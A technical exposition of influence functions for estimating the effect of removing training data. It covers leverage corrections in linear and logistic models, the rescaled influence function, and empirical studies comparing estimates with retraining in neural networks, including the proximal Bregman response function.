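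The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and has a unique minimum, that training reaches it, and that the removed example has little weight. If many parameter settings minimise the loss, retraining can end at any of them, so there is no single correct change to predict. In linear and logistic regression, an L2 penalty on the parameters guarantees a unique minimum.

Convergence matters because removing one example has a small effect. Suppose a model estimates the mean of 55,000 numbers, one of which lies 10 away from the mean. Removing that number shifts the mean by about 0.00018. If the original run stopped 0.001 short of its minimum and the retrained model reaches its own, the leftover 0.001 is more than five times the effect of the removal. The errors cancel only if both runs happen to stop equally short.

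Fisher and colleagues bound the error of the tangent line for generalised linear models when an example gains a small extra weight ε. They assume that the curvature of each example's loss cannot change faster than a certain relative rate R as the parameters move. For logistic regression, R can be the length of the longest input. Their bound depends on

(R/√μ) (√(d/n) + ε),

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the population Hessian and d is the effective dimension. The guarantee is therefore weakest when inputs are long and the loss has very flat directions. It is also loose for very small weights. At ε = 0 the tangent line is exact by definition, but the √(d/n) term remains.

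### Leverage and the exact relation for least squares

For least squares, we can calculate exactly how much the example's weight matters. Let the loss be ½(y − θᵀx)² and let A = XᵀX be the sum of xxᵀ over the training set, so that H = A/n. If r = y − θ̂ᵀx is the residual of the removed example, its gradient is −rx, and the influence estimate is

(1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z) = −A⁻¹x r.

The Newton step, which is exact here, replaces A with A − xxᵀ, the matrix for the remaining data:

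θ̂₋z − θ̂ = −(A − xxᵀ)⁻¹x r.

To compare the two, define h = xᵀA⁻¹x. Then

(A − xxᵀ)A⁻¹x = x − x(xᵀA⁻¹x) = (1 − h)x,

and multiplying both sides by (A − xxᵀ)⁻¹ gives (A − xxᵀ)⁻¹x = A⁻¹x/(1 − h). The true change is therefore

θ̂₋z − θ̂ = −A⁻¹x r/(1 − h),

which is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. In other words, the influence estimate has the right direction but is too small by the factor 1 − h.

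The example's leverage, h, depends only on the inputs and equals how much the model's prediction for the example would rise if its label rose by 1. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. At h = 1 the fit passes through the example whatever its label, because the other examples leave the parameters unconstrained in one direction. Removing the example then leaves the matrix A − xxᵀ, which has no inverse, so the minimum is no longer unique.

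Estimating a mean is least squares with x = 1 for every example, so A is 4 and h is ¼ for the earlier set of four numbers.

The leverages of all n examples add up to p, the number of parameters, so their average is p/n. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, the influence estimate is typically about 1% too small. With 500 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average leverage is ½, and the estimate for an example with that leverage is half the true change.

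Unequal leverages can also change the ranking. Consider a line through the origin fitted to four examples:

| Input | Label | Residual | Leverage | Influence estimate | True change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 0.08 | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.13 | −0.50 |

The fitted slope is 1. The first example has the largest estimated influence, but removing the last one changes the slope almost three times as much. The last example has a small residual partly because it pulls the line towards itself, and the influence estimate does not account for how far the line moves once that pull is gone.

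### Logistic regression on MNIST

Koh and Liang compared the estimate with actual retraining on ten-class MNIST. They trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images, with an L2 regularisation strength of 0.01. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses approximate curvature and converges well on convex problems. They picked a test image that the model misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effect on its loss, and retrained the model 500 times, leaving out a different one each time.

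When Koh and Liang ran CG to an exact solution, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. LiSSA was also accurate when they averaged 10 repeats of 5,000 iterations each. A single repeat gave noisier estimates but still identified the most influential images, even though its 5,000 samples covered at most 9% of the training set. They report the same pattern for other test images.

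These conditions are favourable because the loss is smooth and the regularisation makes the minimum unique. For a model with several outputs, one can define an example's leverage as the total over the directions it constrains. The average leverage is then at most 7,840/55,000, or 14%, and regularisation makes it smaller.

The test is also limited to images with large predicted effects. A close match means that these 500 predictions were right, but the test would have left out an image with a large actual effect and a small predicted one, like the last example in the table above.

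### A loss with a kink

Koh and Liang also tested a loss that is not differentiable everywhere. They trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. It uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s), where s is the label (±1) times the model's output. This loss falls with slope −1 until s reaches 1 and is zero from there on, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, s = 1, where it is undefined.

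They set the derivatives at the kink to zero and computed the influence estimate as usual, but it considerably overestimated the actual changes. They explain that the second derivative carries no information about how close an example is to the kink, so the approximation treats the example's loss as linear everywhere.

The same problem affects the Hessian. The training objective was 0.005‖w‖² plus the mean hinge loss, where w is the vector of parameters. The hinge loss adds no curvature, so H is 0.01I, and its inverse multiplies every gradient by 100. The estimate is then a scaled dot product of gradients, which ignores how the other training examples limit the change in w.

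For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, the penalty 0.005θ², and 100 identical examples, each with the loss max(0, 1 − θ). The minimum is at θ = 1, and it stays there when one example is removed, because the losses on the other 99 still outweigh the penalty when θ is below 1. If training stops at θ = 0.9999, the gradient of one example's loss is −1. The influence estimate of the change in θ is then 1/100 × 100 × (−1) = −1, which predicts that θ will fall to about zero.

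Koh and Liang solved the problem by replacing the hinge loss with a smooth version in the influence calculation only:

t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)).

The smoothed loss approaches the hinge loss as t goes to zero. The estimates used the parameters from the original training run and were compared with retraining on the hinge loss itself. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95 with t = 0.001. It was still 0.91 with t = 0.1, but the estimate got worse when t was too large.

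Smoothing replaces the kink with strong curvature over a narrow band. With t = 0.001, the second derivative at s = 1 is 250. In the one-parameter example, this changes the estimate from −1 to about −0.00002, close to the correct answer of zero. However, the band is so narrow that the second derivative drops to 0.045 at 0.01 away from the kink. A very small t therefore requires accurately trained parameters, or examples that belong at the kink will appear to have no curvature.

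The same method works for a penalty with a kink. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out*, applied it to the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the parameters and sets many of them exactly to zero. They smoothed the penalty, derived the leave-one-out formula and then took the limit as the smoothing vanished. The resulting formula includes only the non-zero parameters, because the curvature of the smoothed penalty at zero grows without bound and keeps the others at zero. The formula ignores the fact that removing an example can occasionally make a zero parameter non-zero.

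### How the error depends on n and p

Older error bounds for convex models assume that the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount at every parameter setting. Logistic regression without regularisation violates this assumption because its curvature falls towards zero as the parameters grow. Adding an L2 penalty of strength w gives the loss a minimum curvature, but the resulting bounds are proportional to 1/w³, which is a million for w = 0.01. If w shrinks in proportion to p/n, which in theory gives good predictions, the bounds grow as data are added.

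In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins replace the global assumption with local ones. The loss on the remaining data needs to curve upwards only near the point where the Newton step lands, and its Hessian must change little along the step. One can check both conditions without retraining.

The proof first bounds the gradient at the end of the Newton step. This gradient would be zero if the Hessian stayed constant, so its length is at most some number C that measures how much the Hessian changed during the step. The slope in any direction from that point therefore starts at −C or higher. If the curvature is at least m, the slope rises by at least m per unit of distance, so the loss must be increasing beyond a distance of C/m. The loss on the remaining data therefore has a minimum within C/m of the end of the Newton step, provided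 the curvature assumption holds that far out. For a convex loss, that minimum is the retrained model.

To get concrete rates from this, Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse logistic regression with independent Gaussian inputs and no regularisation, where both p and the number of removed examples k are much smaller than √n. The table below gives the size of the parameter errors, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is the distance between the influence estimate and the Newton step.

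| Removed examples | Newton step error | Influence estimate minus Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| One | p/n² | p^(3/2)/n² |
| k at random | kp/n² | (k^(3/2) p^(1/2) + k^(1/2) p^(3/2))/n² |
| Worst choice of k | (k² + kp)/n² | (k² + k^(1/2) p^(3/2))/n² |

When the last column is much larger than the Newton step's error, it is roughly the error of the influence estimate. When one example is removed, the influence estimate's error is then larger than the Newton step's by a factor of √p. The change in the parameters is of order √p/n, so the relative error is about p/n for the influence estimate and √p/n for the Newton step. In least squares, p/n is also the average leverage.

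With a million examples and 100 parameters, these rates give a relative error of about 0.01% for the influence estimate and 0.001% for the Newton step. At this scale, the Newton step adds little when removing a single example, and the solver's error could easily be larger than both.

The Newton step is clearly better when k is much smaller than p. When an adversary chooses the worst possible set and k is at least as large as p, both columns are of order k²/n², so the theory doesn't show that either method is better. For random sets, the Newton step is also better when k is much larger than p, and the two methods are comparable when k and p are similar.

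Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the rates for random sets to hold until k and p reach a constant fraction of n, but they have not proved this. Their simulation goes beyond the proven range, with 65,536 examples and 512 parameters, which is twice √n. The Newton step was still substantially more accurate than the influence estimate, especially when many examples were removed. The theory covers only the length of the error in the parameters, but the effect on a test loss also depends on the direction of that error.

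### When leverage does not vanish

More data reduces the average leverage only if the number of parameters, p, does not grow with the number of examples, n. In many applications p does grow with n, and statisticians study this case by letting both grow at a fixed ratio. A single example can then keep substantial leverage no matter how large the data set becomes.

Much of this work concerns leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates a model's error on new data by predicting each example with a model trained on all the others. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error using leave-one-out cross validation* (2020) shows that this estimate remains accurate when p is large. Computing it directly takes n training runs.

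Rahnama Rad and Maleki instead take one Newton step from the full fit for each example. For a generalised linear model, the matrix identity that gave the factor 1 − h for least squares means that all n steps need only one matrix inversion. If ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of an example's loss with respect to its predicted score θ̂ᵀx, the score without that example is approximately

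θ̂ᵀx + (ℓ′/ℓ″) · h/(1 − h).

For squared loss, ℓ′ is −r and ℓ″ is 1, so the squared prediction error on the left-out example is r²/(1 − h)². The plain influence estimate omits the division by 1 − h in the score and gives r²(1 + h)². The two are almost the same when h = 0.01. When h = ½, the exact value is 4r² and the estimate is 2.25r², so a cross-validation score based on the influence estimate would greatly understate the error.

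Rahnama Rad and Maleki proved that the difference between their estimate and exact leave-one-out cross-validation goes to zero as the numbers of examples and features grow together, even if there are more features than examples. They assume Gaussian inputs and sufficiently smooth losses and penalties, but not that most of the true coefficients are zero. They also report accurate results for a simulated lasso problem with 10,000 features and 2,000 examples. But cross-validation averages over all the examples, so an accurate average does not guarantee an accurate estimate for any one example.

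### Rescaled influence functions

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins apply the same correction to data attribution. They calculate the Newton step for each example separately and, to predict the effect of removing several, add the steps together. For a single example, the rescaled influence function is therefore just the Newton step. In logistic regression, the leverage is

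h = (1/n) q(1 − q) xᵀH⁻¹x,

where q is the probability that the model gives to one of the two classes.

They tested it with logistic regression on fixed features from images, sound recordings and emails. Each task had two classes, and the models used mild L2 regularisation. The last column of the table shows, where possible, the average leverage the model would have without regularisation.

| Data set | Parameters p | Examples n | p/n |
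|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 (sounds) | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Cats and dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Cars and trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 (no unique minimum) |
| Enron (spam) | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |

For each data set, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, either at random or in clusters, and refitted the model. They compared the estimated and actual changes in test predictions, test loss and the loss on the full training set. The plain influence estimate was usually too small. The rescaled version was much closer to retraining throughout and usually agreed with the full Newton step, though it was still visibly inaccurate for the sound recordings.

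One experiment added a single mislabelled image of a car or truck to the training set and used influence to predict how removing it would change the model's output on that same image. The influence estimate tended to be too small, and the rescaled version was much more accurate. A user relying on the unscaled estimate to find planted or mislabelled examples would therefore tend to underestimate their effect.

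Two further comparisons link the error to leverage. For a model with 512 parameters trained on up to 40,000 film reviews, the influence estimate was accurate with the full data and became less accurate as Rubinstein and Hopkins used fewer examples. On the dog and fish data, it became accurate only with strong regularisation. An L2 penalty lowers leverage because it adds curvature that does not depend on any single example.

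Leverage can also explain why influence estimates often correlate well with retraining even when they are too small. If all the examples have similar leverages, dividing by 1 − h multiplies every estimate by nearly the same number, which barely changes the correlation. With the cats and dogs, the relationship between the estimates and retraining depended on how the removed examples were chosen, and the influence estimate ranked the sets in the wrong order.

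The correction takes little extra work if H⁻¹ is available as a matrix. With CG or LiSSA, one IHVP per test example is no longer enough, because each leverage xᵀH⁻¹x depends on the removed example's input and so requires its own IHVP. A user could compute leverages only for the examples with the largest influence estimates, but this could miss examples that rank too low because their leverage is high.

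### Removing groups

The influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, and its error generally grows faster than the size of the group. Each member's estimate uses the curvature of the full training set, but removing the group also removes the curvature that all its members contribute.

Removing 100 of 1,000 numbers changes their mean by the sum of the remaining numbers' deviations from the original mean, divided by 900. The influence estimate divides by 1,000 instead, so it is 10% too small. Rescaling each point's estimate by its leverage of 0.001 hardly helps, because it only changes the divisor to 999. In their paper on Newton steps, Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore also multiply the rescaled sum by n/(n − k), where n is the number of points and k is the number removed. In this example, that brings the result within about 0.1% of the true change. They prove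 that for random groups in their Gaussian logistic regression, this second correction makes the method about as accurate as the Newton step for the whole group.

Neither correction accounts for overlap between particular examples. If two examples are near-copies with an unusual input, each has moderate leverage because the other still constrains the same direction. Removing both eliminates that constraint, so the true change can be much larger than the sum of their individual effects. The error bound in Rubinstein and Hopkins's paper on rescaled influence functions measures this overlap between pairs of examples, and the bound grows in proportion to k² when the overlap is fixed.

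## Why the estimate often misses retraining in neural networks

Neural networks violate most of the assumptions that hold for regularised logistic regression. Their loss has many minima, training usually stops before it reaches one, and the Hessian often has negative eigenvalues. An early test on a small network was encouraging, but the estimates agreed much less closely with retraining in later tests on larger networks.

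### A small convolutional network

Koh and Liang trained a convolutional network on 10% of the MNIST training images. They gave it only 2,616 parameters because they had to retrain it many times. The network had not converged after 500,000 iterations, because training it for another 500,000 iterations on all the training data at each step lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added a damping term of 0.01 before running CG.

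In "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions", Koh and Liang picked a misclassified test image and found the 100 training images with the largest predicted effect on its loss. For each training image, they continued training for 30,000 steps without it. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

The set-up favoured agreement between the estimate and retraining. Koh and Liang started every retraining run from the parameters at which they had computed the estimate, so the network probably stayed near the same solution. The network also had fewer parameters than training images, which leaves less room for very different solutions. Finally, the comparison used the 100 training points with the largest predicted effects, and large effects are the easiest to distinguish from the noise of training.

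Correlation also hides much of the effect of unfinished training. Let g be the gradient of the mean loss where training stopped. Koh and Liang show that if an example z gains a small weight ε, a Newton step from there moves the parameters by about

−H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹∇L(z).

The first term is the same whichever example they remove, and only the second is the influence estimate. Extra training therefore adds roughly the same amount to every measured change in loss, and adding a constant does not change a correlation. All 100 predictions could be off by the same large amount and still correlate at 0.86 with the actual changes.

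### Tests on deeper and wider networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a range of networks. They started with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers from three species, because the network was small enough for them to invert its exact Hessian. They trained the network for 60,000 steps on the full data set and retrained it for 7,500 steps from a warm start. They computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes for the test example with the highest loss.

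On Iris, the correlation between the estimate and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it for a network with one hidden layer of five units. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so inverting it required damping of 0.001. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation had also dropped considerably by a depth of eight layers. In a deeper network, raising weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Replacing the exact inverse with LiSSA made only a marginal difference, although the difference was larger in deeper networks. Solver error therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement.

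For larger networks, they estimated influence with LiSSA and removed the 40 training images with the largest estimates, one at a time. After each removal, they retrained from a warm start for 6% of the original number of steps. The table below gives the Pearson correlations between the estimates and the retraining results for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
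|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The two smallest networks did best on MNIST. Weight decay helps less consistently than the Iris result suggests, since three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The differences between the larger networks are uncertain because, with 40 removals, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.08 to 0.51 for a correlation of 0.24 and about 0.21 to 0.70 for a correlation of 0.49.

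The choice of test and training images mattered as much as the network. For LeNet on MNIST with weight decay, the correlation was 0.83 for the test image with the highest loss but 0.28 for one with median loss. In a convolutional network like Koh and Liang's, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It fell sharply when Basu and colleagues removed training images at the 30th percentile of influence instead of those at the top.

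Their largest test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. They chose two test images, removed the 50 training images with the largest influence estimates for each, and retrained for two more epochs, about 5% of the original training time. The correlations were below 0.15 for both.

They then continued training for two epochs without removing any images. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The effect of removing one image in 1.2 million is probably smaller than these changes. The low correlations may therefore be due as much to the retrained model as to the influence estimate.

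### A dispute over the tests

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian still increased with both, so they doubted that high curvature caused poor estimates. They attributed the conflict with the earlier results to the original study's lack of repeats and statistical tests.

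However, their Iris test was easier than a test of a whole network because they computed gradients for only the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the other layers fixed, the cross-entropy loss is convex in the remaining parameters, so the problem is a logistic regression on features the network has already learned. Depth and width would matter less in that setting. The lack of a significant effect also does not prove that depth and width have no effect.

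On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that the estimates' accuracy fell sharply as networks grew. Only a small fully connected network on MNIST gave a significant correlation. They gave two main reasons to doubt that the tests could show the estimates were to blame.

Rank correlation can be high even when the predictions are poor. In two reported cases, the rank correlation was about 0.85, but the predicted changes closely matched the actual changes (apart from their scale) in one case and differed greatly from them in the other. In an extreme case, predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have a perfect rank correlation with actual changes of −5, −4.9 and 10, even though two of the predictions have the wrong sign.

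Warm-start retraining also may not stay near the original solution. One study found that the test loss settled smoothly when the Iris network was retrained but jumped sharply on MNIST, and interpreted the jump as the network leaving its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had earlier defended warm starts by showing that retraining from scratch gave similar parameters and correlations. Neither study establishes whether the estimate or the retraining test is at fault, which would require changing one part of the comparison at a time.

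### Five differences between the estimate and retraining

Bae and colleagues break the disagreement into five parts. Let θₛ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. The table below starts with full retraining and changes one thing in each row until it reaches the estimate LiSSA returns. D(θ) measures how far the model's outputs on the training set at θ are from those at θₛ, and δ is θ − θₛ.

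| Calculation | Objective | Start | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | R(θ) − L(z, θ)/n | original initialisation | |
| Warm-start retraining | R(θ) − L(z, θ)/n | θₛ | warm-start gap |
| Penalised retraining | R(θ) − L(z, θ)/n + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² | θₛ | proximity gap |
| PBRF | D(θ) − L(z, θ)/n + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² | θₛ | non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | ½δᵀGδ − ∇L(z)ᵀδ/n + (λ/2)‖δ‖² | θₛ | linearisation error |
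| LiSSA estimate | the same, solved approximately | – | solver error |

The warm-start gap arises when several parameter settings fit the remaining data equally well. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and fits its two training examples exactly when a + b = 2 and a − b = 2. Gradient descent on the squared error from (0, 0) reaches the only exact solution, (2, 0). Without the second example, every point on the line a + b = 2 is a solution. Cold-start retraining from (0, 0) ends at the nearest one, (1, 1), while warm-start retraining starts at (2, 0) and stays there. The influence estimate also predicts no change, because the model fits the removed example exactly and the gradient of its loss is therefore zero.

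The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. The non-convergence gap comes from stopping training before it converges. In the example with the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose training stops at θ = 5 instead of the minimum, 4. Retraining to convergence without the 10 gives 2, a change of −3. But continuing to train on all four numbers would have changed θ by −1 anyway, so removing the 10 accounts for only −2.

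The linearisation error comes from treating the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, the loss as quadratic in the outputs, and the removed example's loss as linear.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is designed to measure the effect of a removal without the effect of further training. Let f(θ, xᵢ) be the model's outputs for training input xᵢ, and let ℓ(f, yᵢ) be the loss of outputs f when the correct answer is yᵢ. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

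(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss exceeds its tangent at the old outputs fₛ:

Dᵢ(f, fₛ) = ℓ(f, yᵢ) − ℓ(fₛ, yᵢ) − ∇ℓ(fₛ, yᵢ)ᵀ(f − fₛ).

For a loss that is convex in the outputs, Dᵢ is never negative and is zero when the outputs have not changed. For the squared loss ½(f − y)², it is ½(f − fₛ)². Minimising the average divergence is then like training on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels, so θₛ is a minimum of the average divergence. The second term pushes the loss on z up, as removing z from the training objective does.

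In the four-number example with θₛ = 5 and no penalty, the PBRF minimises

½(θ − 5)² − ¼ · ½(θ − 10)².

Its solution is 3.33, a change of −1.67. The influence estimate at θ = 5 is ¼ × (5 − 10) = −1.25. The remaining difference is linearisation error, which is large because the example has only four data points.

The PBRF also explains why the Gauss-Newton Hessian is a natural choice. At θₛ, the derivative of each Dᵢ with respect to the outputs is zero, so the part of its Hessian that contains the network's own curvature vanishes, and the Hessian of the first term is exactly G. Differentiating the PBRF with respect to the weight of z, as in the original derivation, gives a rate of change of (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z) as that weight falls. Replacing H with G is therefore exact for the slope of the PBRF, though it is an approximation for retraining.

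### Which differences are largest

For each model, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. They trained the original network for K epochs and each cold-start network for 1.5K epochs. The cold-start runs used the same initialisation as the original and the same batch order for the first K epochs. The other retraining runs started from θₛ and lasted K/2 epochs. Bae and colleagues computed the influence estimates using LiSSA and G, with λ = 0.001 for most models and 0.01 for the language model.

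They measured each difference as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training set. The table below shows a selection.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
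| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps account for most of the difference between the estimate and retraining in all the neural networks tested. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimate is mostly an accurate approximation of the PBRF rather than of the effect of retraining.

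However, this comparison favours that conclusion. Further training can change a network's outputs by a large amount regardless of n, while the predicted effect of removing one example is of order 1/n. Linearisation and solver errors are errors in that small prediction, so they will normally be small too. A solver error of 0.002 is tiny compared with a non-convergence gap of 4.9, but it could be a large fraction of the predicted change.

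The reference for the solver error was also approximate. Bae and colleagues computed the linearised PBRF by training for K/2 epochs, which may not be long enough to converge in flat directions. Distances between training outputs would hardly show an error there, because along flat directions of G, changes in the training outputs barely affect the loss, often because the outputs themselves barely change.

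The sizes also depend on the order in which the changes are made. The penalty limits the effect of further training as well as the effect of the removal, so the proximity gap partly reflects non-convergence. The sum of the five sizes is an upper limit on the total disagreement, because the changes can partly cancel.

### Agreement with the PBRF

Correlations avoid the problem of comparing a small prediction with a large gap. For networks trained on 10% of MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes from two kinds of retraining and from the PBRF. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation followed by the rank correlation.

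| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network (MLP) | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

Each correlation is based on only 20 removals. Two unrelated sets of 20 numbers have a Pearson correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty, so most of the correlations with retraining are indistinguishable from zero. The MLP's −0.55 is outside that range, but its rank correlation is 0.01, which suggests that a few extreme values produced it. Another table in the paper gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same experiment. The correlations with the PBRF are far too high to be due to chance, though the true value for ResNet-20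 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.92.

The choice of removed examples may partly explain why the warm-start correlations are so much lower than Koh and Liang's 0.86. Koh and Liang removed the images with the largest predicted effects, while Bae and colleagues removed images at random. Most randomly chosen examples have small effects, which the noise of retraining can easily obscure.

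Bae and colleagues also varied one setting at a time in the MLP. Increasing λ reduced the solver error and the linearisation error but widened the proximity gap, the same trade-off as in the four-number example with damping.

Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five differences. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, consistent with other evidence that networks behave more linearly as they become wider. Depth had no strong effect on any of the five differences, unlike in Basu and colleagues' tests.

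### Whether the PBRF is the right target

The PBRF is a target built to match the influence estimate, with the same starting point, damping term and Gauss-Newton curvature. A high correlation between them shows that the remaining approximations are accurate for that target, at least in ranking the removed examples. It does not show that the estimate predicts what the model would have done if it had been retrained without an example.

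Bae and colleagues reply that ordinary retraining can be the wrong target too. If the original run stopped early, the retrained model differs mainly because it trained for longer, which is unrelated to the removed example's influence. They also argue that most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled data, do not need exact leave-one-out results.

One of their experiments supports the first part of this reply without using the PBRF. They continued training from θₛ twice, once with all the data and once without the removed example, and took the difference between the results. In the four-number example, the two runs end at 4 and 2, and the difference of −2 no longer includes the effect of finishing the training. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each target and the influence estimate, this time computed with H instead of G.

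| Data | Ordinary warm start | Difference between two runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Both runs minimise the ordinary training loss, so the improvement does not come from building the estimate into the target. In these small networks, the estimate gives some information about real retraining once the comparison removes the effect of unfinished training. But both runs start from parameters that the removed example has already helped to shape, so they do not show what would have happened if the network had never been trained on it.

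There is less evidence about practical use. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their MNIST training images and ranked all the images by how much removing each one would change its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found over 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions also did better than random checking. An estimate can help find mislabelled images without predicting the size of the change, since these images often have an unusually high loss. In a stricter comparison, using logistic regression on spam emails, Koh and Liang found flipped labels faster with influence than by checking the examples with the highest training loss.

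The right target depends on the user's question. The PBRF is suitable for studying how a particular trained model responds to a small local change. Cold-start retraining is the relevant test for claims about what would have happened if the model had never seen some of its data, such as whether it would have learned a fact without a certain document. The correlations with cold-start retraining above do not support using the estimate for such claims in neural networks.

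### A nearby solution that retraining may not reach

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) show that the lack of convexity is not the main obstacle. Suppose the gradient of the mean loss is zero at θₛ and the Hessian H there has no zero eigenvalue, though it may have negative ones. If the weight of an example z changes by a small enough amount, the new loss also has a point with zero gradient near θₛ. As the weight changes, this point moves at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z), which is the ordinary influence function. If θₛ is a strict local minimum, so is the nearby point.

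The result also holds when training is unfinished and the gradient at θₛ is not zero. In that case, there is a nearby point where the gradient of the new loss equals the old gradient, and the influence function gives how fast that point moves as the weight changes. But the theorem does not establish whether a weight change of 1/n is small enough. The condition on the eigenvalues is also a problem in practice, because most eigenvalues of a network's Hessian are close to zero.

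Nothing guarantees that retraining ends at this nearby point. To see why, Schioppa and colleagues differentiate the whole sequence of training steps with respect to the example's weight. Let sₜ be the derivative of the parameters after t steps. With plain gradient descent on all the data, each step changes it to

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − η(Hₜsₜ + ∇L(z, θₜ)),

where η is now the learning rate of the training run and Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. The first term in the brackets is how an early change affects later gradients.

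If the Hessian and the gradient of z stayed constant, this would be the LiSSA recursion without damping or sampling, apart from the sign and a factor of η. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5, and with η = 0.001, the derivative would be within 1% of the influence function after 1,000 steps. With an eigenvalue of −5, it would be about 146 times as large as the influence function and have the opposite sign. The Hessian and gradient change during real training, so these figures don't apply exactly, but Schioppa and colleagues did find a smallest eigenvalue of about −5 in a ResNet.

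They also prove an upper bound on how far apart two training runs can drift after a small change in the loss. The bound grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps, though actual runs may diverge more slowly. In their experiments with ResNet and the language model BERT, the predictions became less accurate as retraining continued. This happened even when training was deterministic, so random noise cannot be the only cause.

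Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, but not of retraining in general. They therefore propose correcting a wrong prediction by taking a few gradient steps on the influential examples instead of retraining the model without them. Their conclusion fits the interpretation that damping and early stopping limit movement away from θₛ.

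### Random variation between training runs

Two runs on the same data usually produce different networks, because the initial parameters and the order of the batches are random. The effect of removing one of n training examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the variation between runs generally does not. With a large training set, the difference between the original network and one retrained without the example can therefore come mostly from the random seed.

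Even a perfect estimate would then correlate poorly with retraining. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effects across the removed examples, and ν the standard deviation of the random variation in each retraining result. If the two are independent, the expected correlation for a perfect estimate is about

τ / √(τ² + ν²).

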